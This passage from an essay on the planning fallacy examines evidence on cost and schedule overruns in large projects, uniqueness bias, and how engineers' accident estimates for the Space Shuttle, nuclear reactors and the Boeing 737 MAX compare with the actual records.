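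Another experiment, which Collins summarises in *Overconfidence*, may explain part of the inconsistency. Moore and colleagues (2007) found that entrepreneurs gave too much weight to their own situation and too little to their competitors'. Too many entered when an industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard, presumably because they forgot that a hard market would be hard for their competitors too. So the evidence that people generally enter too many markets is weak, but there is some evidence that they neglect their competitors, and that this can lead them to enter too few markets as well as too many.

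### Projects that feel unique

Kahneman and Tversky expected people to ignore the record of comparable cases most when their problem seemed unique, and thought that deep involvement in a project would make it seem unique. Bent Flyvbjerg calls planners' tendency to see their projects as more singular than they are "uniqueness bias". Their profession encourages this bias, since the largest association of project managers defines a project as an effort to create "a unique product, service, or result".

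Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects for *Uniqueness Bias*, to test whether the bias is associated with worse results. The leaders rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that "This project is unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects." Among the 167 projects with usable cost records, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points larger, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 1 to 9 percentage points. Their fitted line puts projects rated 1 at about 6 percent under budget and those rated 10 at about 38 percent over.

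The gap in extreme overruns, meaning those of 76 percent or more, was larger still. The researchers put the risk at 1 percent for a project rated 1 and 37 percent for a project rated 10. (These figures come from a fitted curve, so they are not a count of projects that went wrong.)

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also checked whether the projects were unique. They searched a large database for precedents for the 59 projects that scored 7 or more, and found one for each in the same organisation or industry. At one logistics company, a manager had given a 10 to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse package that the company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites.

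Whether feeling unique causes the overruns is much less clear. The leaders gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and a leader whose budget has just doubled has a strong motive to call the project unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out statistically, but they still think the evidence strongly favours their own explanation. *The Uniqueness Trap*, their later article for managers, calls the bias "the cause of the overruns" from a statistical perspective, which their data don't support.

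A third factor could also cause both the sense of uniqueness and the overrun. Leaders gave higher uniqueness ratings to projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design, and such projects may cost more than anyone expects. The researchers reply that these features didn't predict extreme overruns once they had accounted for perceived uniqueness, but unknowns in the design did predict them weakly in the fuller of their two statistical models. The leaders also described these features in the same interviews, so hindsight could have affected those answers too.

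Two other details make me-too explanations hard to separate from the proposed one, in which managers who feel unique stop learning from others.

If managers did stop learning, schedules should suffer as well as budgets, but perceived uniqueness had no detectable link with delay in the 108 projects that had schedule data. The interviewers also asked whether anyone had compared the business case with a record of past projects, which is almost a direct question about the outside view. The researchers say they dropped variables with no significant link to extreme overruns or perceived uniqueness, and they did not keep that question. A manager's claim to be running a unique project may still be a useful warning sign, whatever explains it.

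### A project without predecessors

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have hardly any relevant record behind them, so experts have to rely on the details of the case. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who are more sceptical of such exceptions, have asked hundreds of managers to name a truly unique project and say that none has managed to. They don't count even the Moon landings as unique, because NASA's leaders insisted at the time that the basic knowledge and technology already existed.

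This goes too far. When one executive suggested text messaging, others in the room answered that the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine had come first. Everything has a precedent if the category is broad enough, but a category that broad is of little use to a forecaster. The inventors of texting could have known that successful communication technologies spread slowly and then quickly, and still not have known whether texting would succeed.

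Sweden's nuclear reactors are a better test. The government needed to know how much to charge the industry for dismantling them, which would take decades, and for storing the waste, which would take centuries. No country had yet carried out a planned shutdown of a whole fleet. The official in charge asked Flyvbjerg for help, but he declined for lack of data. The official had noticed, however, that his consultants' report put the risk of cost overruns below the level Flyvbjerg had found for roads, bridges and railways. This seemed odd, since people have been building those for centuries. He decided to treat the transport figures as a minimum and to raise the estimate as evidence came in.

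He couldn't work out from the comparison what decommissioning would cost, but he could see that the consultants' figure was implausibly low. His reasoning assumes that less experience means larger overruns, and there is some evidence for this. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, which cost more than twice their initial estimates. A project that is the first of its kind can still be compared with other projects that were also the first of their kind.

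Whether a project has precedents also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the cost of a new technology may be hard to compare with anything, but comparing the percentage by which such projects exceed their budgets is much easier. Similarly, an AI lab might find useful precedents for how late its safety work will be, but far fewer for the chance that a new kind of model causes a catastrophe.

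### When to depart from the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, argues in *Planning Fallacy* that people planning a project broadly similar to earlier ones should ask how long those took and ignore everything special about the new one. This strict rule is hard to cheat, but it would have misled the students with the computer exercise. Their habits implied that they would finish after about nine days, on average. They predicted five and a half and took just under seven. They were right to expect to finish sooner than usual, and the rule would have overestimated their time by more than they underestimated it.

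So a forecaster can have good reason to depart from the record. To show they haven't neglected it, they should first say which past cases are comparable and how those turned out, then name a relevant difference in the current case. A talented team and better tools are rarely enough, because most earlier teams had talent and new tools too, and the record already includes their results. The forecaster also needs some evidence that the difference matters. For example, a software team that expects to avoid the usual delay by reusing tested code could check whether earlier teams that reused code were less late. Forecasters should also look for differences that make things worse, as when Kahneman's expert admitted that his team was below average.

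The size of the departure should depend on how well such judgments have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky imagine an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. If the correlation between the editor's past predictions and actual sales is about 0.6, the estimate should move 0.6 of the way from the average to the editor's figure:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

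An editor whose past predictions bore no relation to sales should simply say 4,000.

One objection is that this method will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. This is a good answer for an editor, who can miss an occasional bestseller without much harm, but a less satisfactory one when the exception is a disaster. The spread of outcomes then matters more than the best guess, and even a skilled forecaster can't narrow it much. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.6 between forecasts and outcomes leaves the range of plausible outcomes √(1 − 0.6²), or 80 percent, as wide as the range for the whole class.

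## What the records of large projects show

Governments and companies usually record what they expect a big project to cost and what they end up paying. Researchers have collected these figures for thousands of railways, power stations and IT systems. The figures are the best evidence that professionals, not just students, plan too optimistically. Why they do so is much harder to establish, and researchers have quarrelled over it.

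### Measuring an overrun

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's actual cost exceeds its estimated cost. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, strip out inflation and express it as a percentage of the estimate:

cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost × 100.

A schedule overrun uses the same formula as a cost overrun, with time in place of money. A benefit shortfall is the percentage by which benefits fall below the forecast. Suppose a city expects a railway to cost $400 million, open in four years and carry 100,000 people a day. If it costs $500 million, opens after five years and carries 60,000, the cost and schedule overruns are both 25 percent and the benefit shortfall is 40 percent.

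The estimate usually changes as a project moves from proposal to contract, so the size of the overrun depends on which estimate is the baseline. If a council approves a tunnel at $100 million, signs contracts for $130 million and pays $150 million, the overrun is 50 percent from the decision to build but 15 percent from the contract. Flyvbjerg's team uses the estimate at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had good information. The contract price is the right baseline for judging the contractor. For a study of optimism the earlier baseline seems right, since somebody relied on that estimate in deciding to go ahead.

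The Sydney Opera House shows how much a reported overrun can depend on the budget used as the baseline. The government announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars and the building cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote the architect's son, who maintains that politicians had published a budget one-eighth the size of the real one. A real budget of 56 million would make the overrun about 80 percent, though he put it at 100 percent. If he is right, most of the reported overrun comes from politicians knowingly understating the budget to the public.

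### How often projects miss their targets

Flyvbjerg's best-known figures appear in his 2023 book, *How Big Things Get Done*. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 percent of the projects in his database went over budget, over schedule or both. The other 8.5 percent met both targets, but fewer than 1 percent of all projects also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. This pass-or-fail count is a little harsh, and the sizes of the misses are more informative, because the count treats a project that opens a week late like one that opens ten years late.

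The longest-running data are on transport projects. In Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 projects, published in 2002, 86 percent went over budget and the average overrun was 28 percent. His team reports that later samples of up to 2,062 projects gave similar results. Flyvbjerg (2014) adds in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that overruns have stayed high throughout the 70 years for which comparable records exist.

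Errors in cost and benefit can compound each other. Rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than planned on average, and demand was 51.4 percent below forecast. If benefits rise and fall with passenger numbers, a railway that planners expected to return $1.50 for every dollar spent would return about 50 cents:

1.50 × (1 − 0.514) ÷ 1.447 ≈ 0.50.

Planners who were wrong by this much could easily approve a railway that was never worth building.

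The average cost overrun varies widely by type of project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn found that every Olympic Games since 1960 had gone over budget. Nuclear power also does badly, according to a passage from Flyvbjerg's book quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The largest study of IT projects is *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). Wind and solar power are at the low end. In a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, described by Boston University, the average project cost 40 percent more than planned, but wind and solar projects had less construction risk and were less likely to be delayed.

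| Project type | Average cost overrun | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 172% | None since 1960 on budget |
| Nuclear power | 120% | Took 65% longer than planned |
| IT | 80% | Median project on budget |
| Rail | 45% | Demand 51% below forecast |
| Roads | 20% | Even odds that demand is wrong by more than 20% |
| Wind and solar power | Small | Fewer delays than other energy projects |

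These figures come from different samples and periods, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between a nuclear plant and a solar farm is real. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that researchers link the gap to unit size. Developers usually build hydroelectric and nuclear plants in units of 500 megawatts or more, whereas a bigger solar farm mostly means more of the same panels. The researchers expected that larger wind and solar projects still wouldn't carry the same risk.

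*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) reaches a similar view, suggesting that one-off design and hasty decisions drive extreme overruns and that building from repeated modules helps prevent them. Its comparison of 23 project types establishes that IT has the fattest tail, meaning that extreme overruns are unusually common, but it doesn't prove what causes or prevents them.

### The IT projects

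For the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg's team collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies that agreed to share their records, and the rest from freedom of information requests to US government agencies. The researchers had estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost almost exactly what its planners had expected, and projects came in under budget about as often as over.

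So most of the cost overrun came from a minority of projects. The most extreme was a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

An earlier sample shows the same pattern. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 projects, with one project in six averaging 200 percent. That sixth alone adds 33 points to the average (200 ÷ 6), so the rest must have averaged slightly under budget. Delays may be more common than cost overruns. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than planned.

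### The power-law tail

Statisticians often describe this kind of tail with a power law. Take all the projects that cost more than some multiple *m* of their budget. Under a power law, the share of them that cost more than a larger multiple *x* is

(m ÷ x)^α.

The exponent alpha (α) sets how quickly extreme cases thin out, so a lower alpha means a fatter tail. Doubling the multiple leaves an eighth as many projects above it if alpha is 3, and half as many if alpha is 1.

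Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the IT projects that cost more than twice their budget and published an alpha of 2.3. Their alpha is the exponent of the density curve, which gives the relative frequency of each exact multiple of the budget. The formula here, like the 2025 comparison, uses the exponent for the share of projects above a given multiple, which is always one lower, so their result becomes 1.3.

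Among projects that at least double their budget, the fit then puts the share that cost more than ten times their budget at

(2 ÷ 10)^1.3 ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent.

In the data, 495 projects, or about 11 percent, cost more than twice their budget. Under the power law, about 12 percent of those would cost more than ten times their budget, or about 1.3 percent of all projects. If a manager assumed instead that costs follow a bell curve centred on the budget, with the same 11 percent of projects above double, a tenfold cost would lie about eleven standard deviations out, and the manager would conclude that it never happens. If anything, the power law understates the risk, because more projects passed ten times their budget than it predicts.

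The same fit shows why the average and the typical case come apart. Half of the projects in the tail cost less than 3.4 times their budget, but the average for the tail is

2 × 1.3 ÷ (1.3 − 1) ≈ 8.7 times.

A ninth of the projects thus accounts for about half of the overall average of 1.8 (0.106 × 8.7 ≈ 0.9).

### When there is no average

If alpha is 1 or less, the average doesn't exist. With an alpha of exactly 1 and a tail that starts at twice the budget, half of the tail projects cost between two and four times their budget, a quarter cost between four and eight times, an eighth cost between eight and sixteen times, and so on. Each band has half as many projects as the one before, but they cost twice as much relative to budget, so every band adds the same amount to the average. The bands never end, so the total grows without limit. With an alpha of 1.3, each band adds only about 81 percent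 as much as the one before, so the total approaches a finite limit.

Project costs are finite, and so is the average of any list of finished projects. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of past cases is a poor forecast, because the next extreme case may be large enough to change it. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn report both an average Olympic overrun of 172 percent and a distribution with an infinite mean. The 172 percent figure correctly describes past Games, but a host city shouldn't treat it as the expected overrun for the next one.

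It is uncertain how fat the IT tail is. The 2025 comparison puts IT's alpha at 1 or less, the only one of 23 project types that low. The 2022 study's best fit was 1.3, at which the mean exists, yet its discussion concludes that the average IT overrun "does not exist". That conclusion relies on fits that start much further out, at roughly 7 to 19 times the budget, where there are far fewer projects. It is safer to conclude that the tail is fat enough to make averages unreliable, whether or not alpha is above 1. A few extreme projects could partly explain why the two IT samples have such different average overruns, 27 and 80 percent.

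Delays seem to be less extreme. For the 962 IT projects with schedule data, the researchers' fit gives an alpha of 2.3 in the same convention. By that fit, about a quarter of the projects that ran more than 8 percent late would take over twice as long as planned, but only about 1 in 170 would take over ten times as long. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses these records to judge when safety work will be ready.

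### Optimism, deception and complexity

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo sorted the reasons for bad forecasts into delusion (honest optimism), deception and bad luck. Deluded planners take the inside view and anchor on the first figure they see. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, estate agents valued a house after visiting it and reading a booklet in which the researchers had varied only the asking price, by up to 11 percent either way. The asking price swayed the agents' valuations, though they insisted it hadn't. A project's first budget may hold down later estimates in the same way.

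Deception here means strategic misrepresentation, which becomes tempting when the people who make an estimate gain from approval and know more than the people who grant it. Suppose two towns each want a bridge that will cost $100 million, and the state can pay for only one. One town submits an honest estimate. The other also expects to spend $100 million but submits $70 million, so its low estimate isn't a result of optimism. The second town gets the bridge, and its mayor may win another election before the full cost is known.

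Flyvbjerg gives little weight to bad luck or random mistakes as explanations, because they should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. In the transport data, underestimates were far more common, and random error alone would produce a result that lopsided less than one time in a thousand.

This is a reasonable argument for roads and railways, but the IT projects don't fit it. Underruns were about as common as overruns there, so IT planners look roughly unbiased by Flyvbjerg's test. Most of them had given their estimates as "most likely" figures, and the most common outcome was a cost close to the estimate. With a fat tail of overruns, a planner can be right about the most likely cost and still be far below the average. The mistake is then to treat the most likely figure as if it covered the whole range of outcomes.

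The IT researchers also offer an explanation of the tail that requires no bias. They simulated systems of 300 components, made one component overrun at random, and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly. Across 5,000 runs, the largest overruns followed a power law. The simulation is weak evidence about real projects, because the researchers let the first component overrun by as much as 280 times its planned cost and gave a few components very many connections. But it does show how one component's overrun can grow into a very large one for the whole system, even if no one was unusually optimistic.

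### The critics and the reply

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, objected to the transport findings on the grounds that the 258 projects don't represent transport projects in general, that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overruns, and that it is a false choice to treat underestimates as either errors or lies. They attributed overruns mainly to complexity and changes to a project's scope.

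In the 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, as they had written in the original study. But they argued that it made the projects' record look too good, because managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their figures. They also pointed to an earlier study by Love, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget even when measured from the contract, the baseline that tends to give smaller overruns.

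The critics' best counterexample was a report from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects came in close to their announced costs. Only 34 percent of the 542 projects in its main dataset went over budget. But early figures were missing for 68 percent of projects, and the researchers assumed that these had no early overruns. They also dropped 56 projects with very large overruns. In a smaller set of 51 projects whose data they gathered by hand, 65 percent went over budget, by an average of 52 percent. So overruns may be less frequent in Australia than in Flyvbjerg's sample, but they don't look smaller.

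In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui dismissed the data behind the planning-fallacy explanation as methodological artefacts. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (2019) that the critics had quietly corrected one of 14 statistical errors and ignored the other 13. They also objected that evidence from Ika relied on supervisors' recollections of how 161 projects had gone, since people tend to remember outcomes as better than they were. The objection is fair, but Flyvbjerg's later work on uniqueness bias also relied on managers' ratings made after the event.

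Flyvbjerg's argument that large transport projects tend to go over budget is much the stronger one in this exchange, but his argument about the causes is weaker. He accepts that changes of scope cause overruns but calls bias the root cause, because planners keep underestimating how much the scope will change. This claim is hard to refute, since any unexpected cost can be called an underestimate. To show bias, one has to show that planners could have known better. The steadiness of the transport record helps to show this, because if overruns have been large for decades, planners could have looked up the typical overrun and added it to their estimates.

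### Overruns without biased forecasts

A third possibility is that the forecasts are unbiased and the choice of projects creates the overruns. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selection must produce overruns whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead.

Suppose four equally useful roads would each cost $100 million. Honest planners estimate them at $70, $90, $110 and $130 million. These estimates average $100 million, so they are unbiased overall. The government can afford two roads and picks the two with the lowest estimates. They go over budget by 43 and 11 percent, an average of 27 percent. The government never builds the two roads with excessive estimates, so the record of completed projects omits their errors.

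I chose these numbers to be simple, not typical.

*Optimism bias in project appraisal*, a 2013 working paper, uses examples from a database of projects to indicate that this selection effect can be substantial in practice. The effect can't explain every overrun, since the students who finished late in Buehler's experiments weren't competing for approval. But it does mean that a record of finished projects skewed towards overruns isn't enough to show that the forecasters were biased. The effect doesn't excuse the government either, since the government could expect the projects it favours to cost more than they seem to and set aside money accordingly.

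### Telling error from deception

The size of an overrun doesn't show whether the planner was lying or honestly optimistic, because either could lead to the same low figure. The most direct evidence would be a second estimate that the planner made in private. The planner was probably sincere if that estimate is just as low, and probably misrepresented the cost if it is much higher. If the architect's son is right about the Opera House's real budget, the private figure was much higher. The premier who approved the project also told his people to get far enough with construction that no successor could stop it.

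Planners have sometimes admitted to deception in interviews. One told Martin Wachs, a transport scholar, that he had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost forecasts for a local politician seeking a federal grant. When the railway disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. A planner later told Flyvbjerg's team, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." These interviews are good evidence that deception happens, but they can't show how much of the average overrun it causes. A planner may also find it easier to admit to pressure from above than to incompetence.

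Another test for deception is whether errors are larger when a low estimate wins money than when it doesn't. Eurotunnel, the company that built the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget, and the share price more than tripled before the overruns came to light. The company had a motive to underestimate, but that doesn't prove it deceived investors, because people who stand to gain from a project may also sincerely convince themselves that its estimates are right.

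Flyvbjerg's team also once argued that honest forecasters should improve with experience, so decades without improvement suggested deception. But people who blame each delay on a one-off cause, as Buehler's students did, may honestly fail to learn. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have since treated delusion and deception as complementary explanations, which seems right. There is good evidence that both occur, but hardly any about how much each contributes. The same uncertainty would apply to an AI lab with investors to please, unless outsiders could compare its confidential forecasts with its published ones.

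### What the figures leave out

The IT records omit cancelled projects because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. A lab estimating how late its safety work might be should therefore also consider how often comparable work is never finished.

A larger gap is that overruns and shortfalls measure money, time and benefits, but not the chance of an accident. A dam that costs twice its budget may still be safe, and some of the extra money may have gone on strengthening it during construction. Another dam may come in on budget because its builders skipped that work. Schedule overruns are fairly direct evidence about whether a lab's safeguards will be ready in time, but only indirect evidence about how likely its present models are to cause a catastrophe. A builder who is bad at predicting an opening date may still be good at predicting whether the dam will hold.

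## Engineers' accident estimates compared with accidents

Checking whether builders underestimate disasters as well as costs requires their accident estimates and enough operating experience to count the accidents. Both exist for the Space Shuttle and nuclear power. The Shuttle estimates became known because one of the vehicles had just broken up.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing one Shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

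The split between managers and engineers was less clear for the main engines. Managers again claimed a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300 and an outside consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, about a thirtieth of the Marshall figure. Engineers could therefore give low estimates too.

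NASA also rejected an outside view of its boosters. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that great care might reduce it to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They did not show that carrying a crew made rockets safer.

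NASA officials also treated near misses as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster joint a third of the way through. Tests had shown that the seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied between flights, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

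By July 2005 the Shuttle had flown 113 times and NASA had lost two crews, or one per 57 flights, according to The New York Times (2005). If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been about 1 in 1.6 million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 31 percent, so their estimate fits the record reasonably well.

That estimate may still have been too low for the early flights. NASA later used 30 years of experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage, and collectSPACE reports 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. These figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but there was only one. If the figures were right, the chance of one loss or none would have been about 25 percent, so they are believable, though they could be somewhat high.

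Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' number but didn't claim to know which was right. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, which would be strategic misrepresentation, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they hardly talked to their own engineers.

### Famous disasters as a sample

People study the Shuttle estimates because two Shuttles were lost. Suppose engineers on each of a thousand projects estimate the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, and all of them are right. On average, one project will still have a disaster, and its estimate will look far too low to investigators. Inquiry reports about overconfident engineers would therefore exist even if engineers were perfectly calibrated.

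Selecting the Shuttle because it had accidents cannot explain the gap between the NASA managers' estimate and its record. At their stated odds, there would have to be more than a million similar programmes before one was likely to have two losses in 113 flights. Selection is a much better explanation when the estimate was 1 in 100 and there was one accident in 25 flights, since about a fifth of programmes with that risk would have such a record.

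Nuclear power is a fairer test because the count can include all the reactors that ran without trouble as well as the few that melted down.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Early estimates of nuclear accident risk were little more than guesses. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and estimated the chance of the worst kind of accident at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

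General Electric got the same answer in 1966 by multiplication, as Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts. The company reasoned that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail, and that each would fail about once in a hundred years:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

This is valid only if the failures are independent. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out 12 of them.

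The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more careful. The Atomic Energy Commission began it, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it. About 60 people worked on it over three years. They drew event trees, which trace what could follow an initial failure such as a burst pipe, and fault trees, which trace the ways a safety system could break down. Then they filled in failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators, and added up the chances of every path that ended in a melted core. The total was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors they expected by about 1980. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five either way.

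At the time, reactors of this kind had run commercially for only some 200 reactor-years, too few to test the figure. There are now thousands, and the observed rate is simple to calculate:

rate = number of accidents ÷ reactor-years of operation.

The difficulty is deciding what to count. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, written for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) collected several published counts and made their own for American reactors. The table shows some of these counts beside Raju's.

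| What the count includes | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| Any reactor ever connected to a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
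| Only accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| American water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The choice of definition changes the answer sixfold. Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each reactor's years of operation also count toward the total. That is consistent, but the three meltdowns had one cause, so they provide less information than three unrelated accidents would.

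The 1975 study covered only the two types of reactor then common in the United States, so American reactors are the closest match for its estimate. Its rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies 0.19 accidents in 3,840 American reactor-years, and there was one, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, the chance of at least one was about 17 percent. Siu and colleagues put plausible American rates at roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, a range that easily includes 1 in 20,000. The American record therefore doesn't show that the study was too optimistic, but it could have shown this only if the study had been very wrong. Worldwide, the study's rate implies about 0.76 meltdowns in 15,247 reactor-years. Raju lists eight, about ten times as many, but that list includes accidents in types of reactor the study didn't cover, such as Chernobyl's.

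Critics found clearer faults in how certain the study sounded. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, explains in *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. An outside panel praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and objected that its summary ignored the uncertainty. The NRC then disowned the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, after a small loss of coolant and operator error. The study had identified both as important sources of risk, so it was useful for understanding how a reactor might fail, whether or not its accident estimate was right.

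Current models put the risk at American plants between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. That average matches the 1975 figure, but Siu and colleagues consider the match largely a coincidence. The newer models include the risk from earthquakes, fires and floods inside the plant, which the 1975 study didn't quantify. When plants first included these hazards in their estimates in the 1990s, the average was about twice as high as it is today. Changes to both the plants and the models have since lowered it.

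### Safer designs

Siu and colleagues object to using the worldwide record as a forecast, because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Model estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by more than a factor of ten from plant to plant, and operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. The objection is sound, although they work in a field that depends on these models. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* also notes that the accident rate fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl in 1986.

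The Shuttle became safer too, though not steadily. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's risk model to the programme's earlier flights and found little improvement over the first 25. The risk then fell in steps, mainly after the Challenger and Columbia accidents exposed its causes, and was almost ten times lower by the end of the programme. It also rose at times, when NASA gave up safety margin for performance.

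An old accident rate can therefore exaggerate today's danger. But the old estimates were about the machines people were using then, so later improvements don't justify them. If much of the improvement comes from learning from accidents, builders can't count on it before the first accident.

Reactor vendors' estimates depend heavily on new designs being safer than earlier ones. Westinghouse puts core damage in its AP1000 design at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, and the French company Areva puts its EPR at about 1 in 1.4 million. Raju calculates that figures like these are almost certainly wrong, even if safety has improved exponentially as the industry gained experience. However, the calculation assumes at most a 50-fold improvement since the first commercial reactors, and getting from the observed rate to Westinghouse's would take about a thousandfold improvement. That assumption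 rules out the vendors' figures almost by itself, so Raju's extremely high confidence should carry little weight.

The vendors also have little experience to check their estimates against. They claim one accident in 2 million reactor-years, but all the world's reactors together had run for only about 15,000. Their estimate therefore depends on the model being right about combinations of failures that nobody has seen.

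### Estimates that were accurate or too high

Engineers predict failures of parts much better than accidents at whole plants. Siu and colleagues report that when the NRC compared the component failure rates in its models with operating experience, the two were generally consistent. For whole safety systems, such as emergency cooling, the estimates were reasonably close for four of the five types compared, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. This is to be expected, since parts such as pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and correct their estimates.

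Some early estimates were too pessimistic. Before good data existed, analysts asked experts how often the events that can start an accident would occur. The experts' estimates were higher than the rates in later statistics, apparently because they could easily imagine things going wrong.

During Apollo, a risk analysis put the programme's chance of success at less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the analyses. Astronauts then landed on the Moon six times, which seemed to vindicate him, and NASA carried the habit of doing without risk calculations over to the Shuttle.

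The outside consultant on the Shuttle's engines may also have been too pessimistic. NASA flew 113 flights without losing a Shuttle to its engines. The chance of that was only 10 percent if the failure rate was 2 in 100 flights. If the rate was 1 in 100, the chance was 32 percent, so the record would not be surprising.

So there is no general rule that technical people underestimate danger. The largest known errors come from managers and from calculations that left out a cause shared by several failures or an unexpected interaction. Calculations can also leave out how people behave in an emergency.

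### The pilots in the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so wrongly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had assumed, in line with federal guidelines, that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions about pilots, as well as design flaws, poor management and weak oversight. The committee found that in a Boeing simulator test in 2012, six years before the first crash, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the situation "catastrophic".

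In its 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board said that the crews in the accidents did not respond as Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed. The report's explanation, quoted in Aerospace America, is that several simultaneous alerts together did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumption about response times was wrong, according to CBS News.

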